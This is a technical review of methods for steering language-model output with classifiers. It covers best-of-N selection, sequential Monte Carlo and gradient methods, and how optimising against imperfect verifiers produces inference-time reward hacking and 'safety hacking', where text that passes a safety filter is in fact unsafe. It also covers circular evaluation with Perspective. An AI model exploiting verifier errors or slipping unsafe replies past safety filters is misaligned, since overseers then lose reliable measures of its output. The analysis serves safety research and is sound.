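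### When a few drafts carry all the weight

The method breaks down when one or two drafts hold nearly all the weight, since the program is then still paying for $N$ drafts but getting information from only a few. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten drafts with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one draft has 91% of the weight and the other nine have 1% each, the effective sample size is only 1.2. Loula and colleagues copy and drop drafts only when the effective sample size is below a threshold, such as a third of $N$.

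Copying evens out the weights but reduces variety. If the program turns one strong draft into nine copies, all nine share the same opening and any mistake in it. After several rounds, every surviving draft may descend from a single early prefix. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) points out that the effective sample size doesn't measure this loss, because nine identical copies with equal weights score as high as nine different texts. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores some variety by proposing changes to the copied drafts and accepting each change with a probability that preserves the target distribution.

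Rare properties make the problem worse. Without copying, the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that produces the drafts. For a pass/fail rule and an unsteered model, the number is roughly $1/Z$, where $Z$ is again the share of outputs that pass. Rejection sampling needs the same number on average.

Copying can reduce this number only if the checks detect failures early. "I've met houseplants with more to say than you" looks harmless until its last few words. If most of the drafts are heading for an insult like this, the verifier may detect it too late to redirect them. A learned forecast can help. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains such forecasts, called twist functions, to score partial texts by how they are likely to end. They serve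 the same purpose as FUDGE's predictor, but the weights can correct their errors.

Ahmed and colleagues cite the loss of variety and the large number of samples as reasons to prefer SConE. But their experiments don't include sequential Monte Carlo, so they don't show which method works better on toxicity or sentiment.

### Choosing between the approaches

None of these papers compares selection, prefix scoring, gradients and sequential Monte Carlo in a single experiment. The methods do differ clearly in what they require:

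| Approach | Access needed | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Finished texts and any classifier | N complete texts, written in parallel | Common properties and closed models |
| Prefix scoring | Next-token probabilities and a trained predictor | From 20% extra time (TRACE) to about 2–4 times as long (DExperts) | One property, used constantly |
| Gradients: PPLM and MuCoLA | The internals of the language model and a compatible classifier | About 280 times as long (PPLM) or 15–20 times (MuCoLA) | Research, and short passages with several constraints |
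| Gradients: SConE | Next-token probabilities and the verifier's gradients | At least 10 drafts for every token | Rare properties with no trained predictor |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | A model that can continue partial texts, and a check that can score them | N drafts in parallel, plus the checks | Code and other output where errors show early |

The choice of method often depends on how much access the operator has to the models. A company that rents a model through an interface without token probabilities can't use prefix scoring or SConE. But if the interface can continue a given text, the company can go beyond selection and run a simple form of sequential Monte Carlo one sentence at a time. SConE needs less access to the language model than PPLM or MuCoLA does, but it needs the verifier's gradients, which a hosted service like Perspective doesn't provide. SConE's formula also assumes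 that the drafting network and the verifier divide text into the same tokens, so an operator who combines two ready-made models may have to match their vocabularies first.

If access isn't a constraint, the choice of method next depends on how often the unsteered model produces acceptable text. Selection is enough if it often does, but if it rarely does, the best method depends on the task. For a permanent requirement, such as a children's service that must always use simple language, the operator can train a prefix scorer once and then steer every reply with little extra computation. SConE makes more sense for a property that changes from one job to the next, because it works with an existing classifier and needs no training. For code, sequential Monte Carlo has the best evidence, and its checks can be ordinary programs.

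## How optimising against an imperfect classifier goes wrong

Every steering method searches for texts that the verifier scores highly. Some of these texts have the desired property, and others score highly only because the verifier misclassifies them. Over-optimisation means raising the score until the desired property stops improving or declines. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

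### Garbled text with good scores

MuCoLA, the gradient method that revises a whole passage at once, is an extreme example. Most of its best-scoring passages were garbled until Kumar and colleagues made it move each vector to the nearest token's embedding after every revision.

They attribute this to neural networks being fragile when their inputs change in unfamiliar ways. GPT-2 Large has about 50,000 token embeddings in a space of 1,280 dimensions, so almost no point in that space corresponds to a token. Training doesn't constrain the scores at the other points, and following the gradient will lead to them if their scores happen to be good.

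Moving the vectors back limits the search to sequences of real tokens, but classifiers misclassify some of those too. *ToxiGen* (2022) describes a decoder designed to find such errors. It steers a model towards toxic statements that a classifier scores as harmless.

### Random errors and errors at the extremes

Selection exaggerates quality even if the verifier's errors are pure chance. Suppose a text's score $S$ is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected quality of a text with score $s$ is then

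$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s-\mathbb{E}[S]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, only half of any gain in the score comes from better quality. But quality still rises with the score, so noise of this kind can't explain a decline in quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, blame the decline mainly on errors at the extremes. A verifier learns patterns that hold among ordinary texts and applies them to texts unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the verifier may reward length without limit, and a search will favour answers that are far too long.

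Gao and colleagues measured the effect for reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer, in experiments on models from the GPT-3 era. Human ratings cost too much for an experiment of this size, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and measured the gold model's scores for those answers.

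For best-of-N, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that value, which means four times the divergence. Because the divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of $N$, the decline can be slow. If the peak came at 19 draws, the gain would last until about 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with a test up to 60,000.

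Larger proxies and more training data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for the effect of the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes this gap. Making the language model larger didn't make over-optimisation noticeably worse. The experiments can't capture every source of error, because the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people.

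### When more draws must make the text worse

Khalaf and colleagues define "inference-time reward hacking" in steering methods as the case where, beyond some setting of the method, true quality is lower even though the verifier's average score and the divergence from the original model keep rising. They call this setting, which for best-of-N is a number of draws, the hacking threshold.

Let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that a text's score beats, and $r(u)$ the average true quality of texts at that level. The average quality under best-of-N is

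$$Q(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

As $N$ grows, the integral depends increasingly on values of $u$ close to 1. Quality must therefore eventually fall if $r$ slopes downwards at the very top, where a higher score then means a worse text. This happens even if the verifier ranks all the other texts correctly.

In one of their examples, quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, which peaks at about the 92nd percentile of the score. With quality rescaled to a maximum of 1, the formula gives:

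| Draws | Average score percentile | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 92 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.03 |

With 1,000 draws, the chatbot would do worse than with no selection at all.

$Q(N)$ can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that it has at most one for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose texts have a quality of 1 up to the 90th percentile of classifier score, 0 from there to the 99.9th, 1 again up to the 99.999th, and 0 above that. Average quality is then 0.90 with one draw, 0.07 with 30, 0.92 with 3,000 and almost 0 with a million. The theorem does hold if, as the score increases, quality rises to a single peak and then falls. An operator who sees quality decline at $N = 30$ can't rule out a recovery at larger $N$, but has no reason to count on one.

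The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of texts and returns the one with the highest score. The number is 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. The operator can set $\mu$ to any positive value, whereas $N$ must be a whole number. The method also stays almost as close to the original model as is possible for a given average score. If scores are evenly spread, as the paper assumes, its divergence from the original model exceeds the minimum by at most 0.007 nats. But it still selects texts by the verifier's imperfect score, so it over-optimises too if $\mu$ is too large.

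### The wrong answer that ranked first

Mathematics problems are a convenient test because a program can check the answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B for each problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They used a reward model called OASST to select one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when selecting from 512 answers per problem.

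One problem is to find the difference between the amounts of laundry that Raymond and David do. The answer that the OASST reward model ranked first out of 1,000 is laid out in numbered steps. It includes the fact that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but then halves David's amount by mistake and arrives at 50 pounds instead of 100. The answer looks careful, which evidently raises its score.

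The correction that Yu and colleagues propose lowers the score of answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a text, using the language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems. The prediction tends to be accurate for typical texts and poor for unusual ones. Selection then uses the corrected score

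$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the reward model's representation, $P$ is the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The laundry answer dropped from 1st place to 996th.

Yu and colleagues also tested the penalty without the reward model and tried the same trained network on two harder collections. Each cell gives the peak accuracy, then the accuracy at $N = 512$.

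| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the correction removed most of the decline and raised the peak. But choosing the most typical answer, without judging its quality, did almost as well. On the harder datasets, choosing by typicality alone did better than combining typicality with the reward model, so the reward model was making the selection worse.

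Part of the improvement may come from formatting. The prompt specified a fixed format for the final answer. The laundry answer didn't follow it, and the penalty favours answers that do. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% suggests that a program checking the answers couldn't parse many of them.

The correction needs no new human labels, since the network learns from the model's own answers. The network does need training, and calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the text with the reward model. The network also has to be fairly weak. Versions that predicted the representations more accurately were worse at selection, because they also predicted the representations of unusual texts well.

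### Safety hacking

Many systems use two scores, filtering drafts with a safety classifier and then choosing the most helpful one that passes. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are unsafe, and the classifier passes 5% of the unsafe drafts and 98% of the safe ones. The share of accepted drafts that are unsafe is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.05}{0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.98} \approx 0.56\%$$

Now suppose the program collects 64 accepted drafts and returns the one with the highest helpfulness score. In the worst case, this score always puts unsafe drafts above safe ones, so one false acceptance among the 64 is enough. The chance of returning an unsafe text is then

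$$1 - (1 - 0.0056)^{64} \approx 30\%$$

| Accepted drafts to choose from | Chance of an unsafe result, worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56% |
| 8 | 4.4% |
| 64 | 30% |
| 512 | 94% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row. If the program chose at random among the accepted drafts, the risk would stay at 0.56% however many there were.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, call it safety hacking when a system returns a text that passes the safety classifier but is actually unsafe. Their analysis covers cases less extreme than the example. For any helpfulness score $t$, let $a$ be the probability that a draft is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$. Let $b$ be the same probability for an unsafe draft. With $N$ drafts in total,

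$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \ge (1-a)^N - (1-a-b)^N$$

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one accepted unsafe draft scores above $t$ and no accepted safe draft does. If 1% of all drafts are unsafe drafts that pass the filter and score higher than any safe draft can, the bound is 63% for 100 drafts and 99% for 500.

Choosing the highest-scoring draft can favour unsafe text even when unsafe drafts score lower on average. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, accepted unsafe texts had an average score of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for safe ones, but their scores had five times as much random error. The share of unsafe results rose from 2.3% with one draft to 99.96% with 8,192, because the most overrated texts were nearly always unsafe.

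The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 harmful prompts from three safety benchmarks and drew 256 replies to each from Qwen2.5-7B. They filtered the replies with Llama Guard 3, ranked those that passed with a reward model called Beaver, and used a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to judge which were really unsafe. The share of unsafe results rose from 9.1% with one reply per prompt to 13.4% with 256. The high starting rate is unsurprising, given that the prompts were harmful and the filter missed about a third of harmful items in Hu's tests.

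An unsafe result can occur because no safe draft passed the filter or because an unsafe draft outranked the safe ones. With 256 drafts, the lack of a safe alternative accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of the rate of unsafe results, and the ranking accounted for the rest. When Wachi and colleagues kept the same drafts and filter but replaced Beaver with a newer reward model, Skywork, the rate fell to 6.8%. One plausible reason is that a helpfulness score can favour a reply that complies with a harmful request over one that refuses. An operator has to test the filter and the ranking together, because an audit of the filter alone would have given the same result for both systems.

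These rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which also makes mistakes. Its errors could make the rates too high or too low, but they are less likely to explain why one ranking raised the rate and the other lowered it.

### Warning signs

The verifier's score keeps rising during the decline, so it can't be used to detect it. Loss of fluency is one of the easier signs to measure. In the detoxification tests in *Air-Decoding* (2023), leaving out a step that rebalances the steering signal could lower toxicity further, but fluency got worse. Weng and colleagues describe a similar trade-off when TRACE enforces its constraint more strictly. Some loss of fluency is normal under a strict constraint, but it is suspicious when the score is still improving and readers see no difference.

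Fluent text can also be over-optimised, as the laundry answer shows. An operator should read the highest-scoring outputs and look for a shared feature, such as unusual length, numbered steps or a stock phrase of praise. If the feature is more common in these outputs than in randomly chosen ones, the verifier may be rewarding the feature itself.

Disagreement between verifiers is another sign. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. The models' accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two separately pretrained models each picked the best of the same 16 texts, their picks differed more than half the time. Each model also scored its own picks higher than the other models did. Accuracy on ordinary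 texts is therefore a poor guide to which verifier will stay reliable when used to select texts.

### Stopping earlier

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer texts, but an operator who draws too few loses real improvements. Finding the best number requires some independent measure of quality.

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, starts with a set of texts that have both a verifier score and a true quality score. It converts the verifier scores to percentiles and finds the $N$ at which the average quality stops rising:

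$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

In the earlier example with a peak at the 92nd percentile, the solution is $N \approx 12.5$, and 12 and 13 draws are equally good. HedgeTune can also set $\mu$ for Best-of-Poisson, or the parameter that controls how strongly soft best-of-N favours high scores.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the approach on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, after reversing the relationship between score and quality at the top of the scale. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a tuned soft best-of-N did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more draws.

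A more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A larger reward model supplied the true scores, and small proxies learned from 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. In half of the set-ups, 25% of the labels were noisy, to imitate disagreement between annotators. Over-optimisation was stronger with noisy labels and with less training data. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. For some proxies, quality fell from the start, and it was best not to select at all. For others, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large $N$, so a single turning point isn't guaranteed to be a peak.

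The test used about 10 million true scores, which only a model could feasibly provide. Real operators would need far fewer, but HedgeTune still requires a true score for every text in its calibration set. People or a slower, more expensive model must supply these scores, and then new ones whenever the verifier or the language model changes.

A newer method, from *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), needs only one true score per prompt. It estimates how each value of $N$ would perform by reweighting ordinary outputs. Best-of-N makes a text at score percentile $u$ about $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as in ordinary sampling. For $N = 16$, a text at the 99th percentile gets a weight of about 14, and a text at the median gets a weight close to zero. A second model's predictions of quality make the estimate more precise, and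 the reweighted true scores correct the errors in those predictions.

The estimate gets unreliable for large $N$. Among 1,319 labelled texts, the size of the GSM8K test set, only about five would fall in the top 1/256 of scores. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a cautious rule that compares the lower ends of the confidence intervals for the improvement over a single draw, and defaults to $N = 1$ if none is above zero. In their tests, this rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate, but it can miss real improvements when there is little data.

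### Staying near the original model

Another remedy is to limit how strongly selection can favour any text. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-N gets worse once $N$ passes a critical value, and proposes a form of rejection sampling that doesn't. In the paper's GSM8K tests, the new method's accuracy stayed level as the number of draws grew.

Wachi and colleagues adapt the idea to filtered drafts. Instead of always taking the draft with the highest score, the program gives each accepted draft a probability proportional to

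$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the helpfulness score, cut off at fixed limits. The program sets $\tau$ so that these weights average 1. A larger $\beta$ spreads the probability over more drafts.

They also prove a limit on the risk. Let $\kappa$ be the share of accepted drafts that are unsafe, and $C$ the average factor by which selection has raised the probability of the texts it returns. Then

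$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \le \kappa + \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

With $\kappa = 0.56\%$ and $C = 2$, the risk is at most about 8% however many drafts the program generates. Best-of-64 has a $C$ of about 32, so its risk is at most 42%, which is consistent with the 30% in the worked example.

This restraint also limits how much good texts gain. Yu and colleagues call the method of Huang and colleagues overly conservative, since it rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$. Restraint keeps the result close to the filter's own error rate even when the ranking happens to favour safe texts, so it can increase the risk. With Skywork as the reward model, the restrained method returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for best-of-N.

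The best method may also depend on the definition of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate, how often a text beats another in a direct comparison. It proposes a variant of best-of-N that provably avoids reward hacking by this measure, and shows that earlier remedies are suboptimal.

### Combining verifiers

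If verifiers make different mistakes, a text that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models in several ways. One method subtracted the standard deviation of the scores from their average, which penalises disagreement. Suppose three verifiers give a bad text 0.95, 0.40 and 0.35, and a good one 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The first verifier alone would choose the bad text, but the combined score is 0.29 for the bad text and 0.71 for the good one.

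Combinations of models did better than single models, especially when each member was pretrained separately. They didn't eliminate over-optimisation, because the members shared some errors. In one published example, every member gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer the question.

Shared errors matter just as much for safety filters. If the worked example had a second classifier with the same error rates, and the two made mistakes independently, only 0.25% of unsafe drafts would pass both. The worst-case risk with 64 accepted drafts would fall from 30% to about 2%. If both classifiers passed exactly the same unsafe drafts, the risk would hardly change. An operator can estimate how much their errors overlap by running both on known unsafe texts.

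Running five verifiers takes about five times as much compute as running one, and pretraining five separate models takes a lot of compute too. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, in which several small scoring layers share one large network. But sharing a network makes the layers more likely to make the same errors, which removes part of the benefit of having several. Combining filters also rejects more safe drafts, since a draft has to pass all of them. If two independent filters each reject 2% of safe drafts, together they would reject about 4%.

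### Why training can make the errors last

Steering during decoding leaves the language model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-N as using the reward model to rerank outputs, not as a training objective. If an operator discovers that a classifier favours long-winded replies, switching it off immediately restores the model's original behaviour.

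In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training changes the model's weights to favour whatever the verifier rewards, so the model can learn to repeat outputs that the verifier wrongly rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this when they trained language models with reward models. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when rewarded for general quality, while a chatbot overused formulaic layouts. Removing the reward model after training doesn't undo these changes.

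Operators often train a model on outputs that a verifier selected, to get the benefits of best-of-N sampling with less compute. The new model then learns to imitate the verifier's mistakes along with its good choices. The selected texts therefore need an independent check before they become training data.

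## Using the same classifier to steer and to evaluate

Circular evaluation means judging a steered model with the classifier that steered it, or with one that makes the same mistakes. Steering with a classifier favours texts that the classifier overrates, so the steered model's scores tend to be too high. Many papers on steering still use these scores to measure success.

### How much selection inflates the score

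The model from the previous section, $S = X + Z$, shows the size of the problem. Let the true quality $X$ and the classifier's error $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The errors cancel out over ordinary outputs, so the average score is correct.

If we now draw 10 texts and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages $1.54 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.18$, because the highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 and the score has a variance of 2. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts for half of this gain. True quality rises by 1.09 on average, so the steering classifier overstates the improvement by a factor of two. With 100 draws, the score rises by 3.55 and true quality by 1.77.

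A second classifier can check the result. Suppose its score is $S' = X + Z'$, where its error $Z'$ also has variance 1 and has a correlation of $\rho$ with the first classifier's error. Its average score for the selected text is

$$\mathbb{E}[S'] = \frac{\text{Cov}(S', S)}{\text{Var}(S)} \times 2.18 = \frac{1+\rho}{2} \times 2.18 = 1.09\,(1+\rho)$$

| Correlation between the errors | Gain on the second classifier | True gain |
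|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 1.96 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

The second classifier doesn't have to be more accurate than the first. Its errors are just as large in this example, but if they are independent of the first classifier's errors, its average score is correct.

Two classifiers trained on the same labels are only partly independent. If annotators misread a dialect, both classifiers can learn the mistake. Both can also pick up the same shortcut, such as treating the word "gay" as a warning sign. Other errors will differ, because they depend on the network and the details of its training.

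Close agreement between two classifiers doesn't prove that their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.9 between their scores could mean that both are accurate and their small errors are unrelated. But in the model above, where half of each score's variance is error, the scores would also have a correlation of 0.9 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality.

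Circular evaluation can also rank methods wrongly. For example, a rival method might raise true quality by 1.5 without using the first classifier or exploiting either classifier's errors. That is better than best-of-10, which raises true quality by 1.09, but the first classifier would measure a gain of 2.18 for best-of-10 and only 1.5 for the rival. The second classifier would also rank them wrongly if $\rho$ were above 0.38.

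### SConE's "ground truth"

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE, their gradient-based steering method, with the same RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier that steered the model, which makes the evaluation circular. They argue that because the classifier steers generation, its score can be interpreted as the "ground truth" measure of toxicity. Their sentiment and topic tests follow the same protocol.

In the sentiment test, the language model, the classifier and the prompts are also all based on IMDb film reviews. Ahmed and colleagues expect the classifier to be reliable because it was fine-tuned on such reviews. This is a good reason to trust its scores for ordinary IMDb reviews, but a weaker one for SConE's outputs, because the method steered them towards high scores.

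The fluency measure isn't circular, because Ahmed and colleagues calculated perplexity with Llama-3-70B, which they didn't use for steering. Perplexity can detect garbled text, but a fluent insult that the toxicity classifier misses would get good scores for both fluency and toxicity.

Comparing SConE with best-of-10 is fairer than comparing it with the unsteered model, because the same verifier chose the best-of-10 outputs, so both methods benefit from its errors. In the simple model, expected quality rises by half as much as the score for any method that only selects by score, so the method with the higher score would also produce the better text. But SConE might benefit more from the verifier's errors than best-of-10 does, because following the verifier's gradient could lead it to errors that rarely turn up in ordinary sampling. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened.

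### LiSeCo's guarantee

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, steer a model by changing its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass on as it writes. For each layer, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activation $x$ how toxic the text is:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$$

Here $w$ is a list of learned weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the estimate exceeds a limit $p$, the program adds the smallest change that brings it down to the limit:

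$$\theta = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\; w$$

If the estimate is already below the limit, the program changes nothing. An activation with only two numbers, $x = (1,\, 0.5)$, and weights $w = (3, 4)$ give $w \cdot x = 5$ and a probe estimate of 0.993. This is above a limit of 0.5, so the program applies the formula, which gives $\theta = (-0.6, -0.8)$. Adding $\theta$ to $x$ gives $(0.4, -0.3)$, for which $w \cdot x = 0$ and the estimate is exactly 0.5. The calculation needs no gradients during generation, so it adds very little time.

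Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the toxicity probes on 24,000 comments from a public Jigsaw competition. The comments already had human labels, but the researchers rescored them with a neural toxicity classifier and trained the probes to predict its scores. They then used the same classifier to evaluate the steered outputs. Ahmed and colleagues also used this classifier for SConE. Its developers had trained it on data from the same Jigsaw competition.

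Evaluating LiSeCo with this classifier is still circular, even though LiSeCo doesn't run it during generation, because LiSeCo's probes can learn the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a probe's estimate is $X + Z + W$, where $X$ is true quality, $Z$ is the classifier's error, and $W$ is the additional error from imitating the classifier imperfectly. If all three are independent with variance 1, choosing the best of 10 texts by the probe's estimate raises true quality by 0.89 on average and the classifier's score by 1.78. Imperfect imitation makes the selection less effective, but the classifier's score still rises twice as much as true quality. This example is only an analogy, since LiSeCo changes activations instead of selecting texts.

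The method's guarantee covers only the activations. After each change, the probe's estimate is certain to lie within the chosen range, and measurements on three language models confirmed this. The guarantee would cover the text only if the probe correctly predicted the classifier's output on the final text for every possible activation, which Cheng and Amo Alonso say is rarely the case in practice. The abstract of an earlier version, *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, is less clear about this limit, describing the intervention as "guaranteed (in-probability)" to steer the model away from regions that correspond to undesired meanings.

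Even a perfect guarantee for the text would only ensure that the classifier scored the text as acceptable. If the classifier missed the insult about houseplants, LiSeCo could produce that insult without violating the guarantee.

The toxicity results may also include a selection effect. Half of the test prompts were ones for which the unsteered model had written a toxic continuation. Even without steering, a second attempt at some of these prompts would probably have produced harmless text. The effect may be small, because the sampling settings allowed little variation.

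A third test, steering from English to Spanish, is much less circular because the probes were trained on parallel sentences whose language was already known, and a separate language classifier judged the outputs. Telling English from Spanish is easy, so the classifier's errors should be small. On prompts like the training data, the average probability that the output was Spanish was 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Gemma's average fell to 0.61 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 on code, often because it wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese.

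### What the steering classifier can measure

Researchers have a good reason to evaluate an algorithm with the classifier that steers it. SConE tries to sample from a model's distribution conditioned on the text satisfying a given verifier, and the verifier's score measures how well it does this. If Ahmed and colleagues had used only human raters and gotten poor results, they couldn't have told whether the algorithm or the verifier was at fault. Cheng and Amo Alonso give a similar reason, since they define the attribute they want to control by the classifier's score.

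Both methods could also have failed these tests, because SConE relies on rough estimates and LiSeCo assumes that a linear probe can capture toxicity. LiSeCo reduced toxicity but couldn't eliminate it even at the strictest setting, according to the classifier whose scores it had learned from. This result is credible because circular evaluation would normally make a method look better than it is.

Rejection sampling, by contrast, always scores 100% when the same filter is used for evaluation, because it returns only texts that passed the filter. Even a filter that accepted texts based on whether they had an even number of letters would give this score. In the earlier example of a safety filter, 0.56% of the accepted drafts were unsafe, although the filter had classified all of them as safe.

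The steering classifier's score therefore supports some claims much better than others:

| Claim | Does the score support it? |
|---|---|
| The algorithm raises this classifier's score | Yes |
| It does so better than another algorithm using the same classifier | Yes, if both get the same amount of computation |
| Readers will find the text less toxic | Only if the classifier still matches readers' judgements on steered text |
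| Toxicity fell by the amount reported | No, because selection inflates the score |
| The method is better than one that uses a different classifier | No, because only one of them had the chance to exploit this classifier's errors |
| No toxic outputs remain | No, because false acceptances count as successes |

Calling the score "ground truth" is fair for the first two claims but misleading for the others, which are usually the ones that matter to an operator.

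### One classifier for a whole field

Circular evaluation can do more damage when many researchers depend on the same classifier. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and sorted them by its main role:

| Role of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
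| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

Perspective was built for another purpose before it was used to evaluate language models. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that its developers had been thinking about "people talking to each other", and that protecting generative models was a new use. Perspective was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Once the main benchmarks relied on it, researchers who wanted to compare their results with earlier work had to use it too.

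Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which Perspective labeled training data, filtered language models' training text, and then evaluated the resulting models. They report that Google and DeepMind used it to filter training data. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless writing in African American English, the filter removes some of that writing. The model then learns less of the dialect, and Perspective's scores for the model's outputs can't show the loss.

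Losing a dialect can even lower a model's measured toxicity when its actual toxicity hasn't changed. For example, a model might never write anything toxic and use a certain dialect in 10% of its outputs. If Perspective wrongly flags 20% of the dialect texts and 2% of the others, the measured toxicity rate is 3.8%. If filtering the training data then makes the model stop using the dialect, and nothing else changes, the measured rate falls to 2%.

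The review doesn't show how common this loop is or how much damage it has done. It assigns each paper only one category, so the counts don't show how often Perspective both filtered a model's training data and graded the model. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative. They also warn that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors may be no better.

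They wrongly give DExperts as an example of a method trained on labels from Perspective. Liu and colleagues trained its expert and anti-expert on comments that people had labelled. They used Perspective to score the outputs, and their test prompts came from a benchmark that used it to classify prompts as toxic or non-toxic. One of the competing methods was further training on non-toxic text selected using Perspective. It did considerably worse than DExperts, so training on data selected with Perspective didn't guarantee a good Perspective score.

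The DExperts evaluation still isn't fully independent. The labelled comments came from a Jigsaw competition, and according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, data sets of this kind underpin Perspective. The experts and the evaluator may therefore have learned some of the same mistakes from the annotators. In the simple model, this would put $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues also had human raters evaluate the outputs, and they confirmed the direction of the result.

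### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving users a version number. It announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all. Users also couldn't keep using an older version.

When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* in 2023, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. They report a 49% net reduction in toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat this figure, but the exact counts give 46%.

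Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares language models on many tasks. HELM had been running for less than six months, but it had scored each model's outputs once and kept the result, so its ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs at the same time. The share of outputs classed as toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs had not changed.

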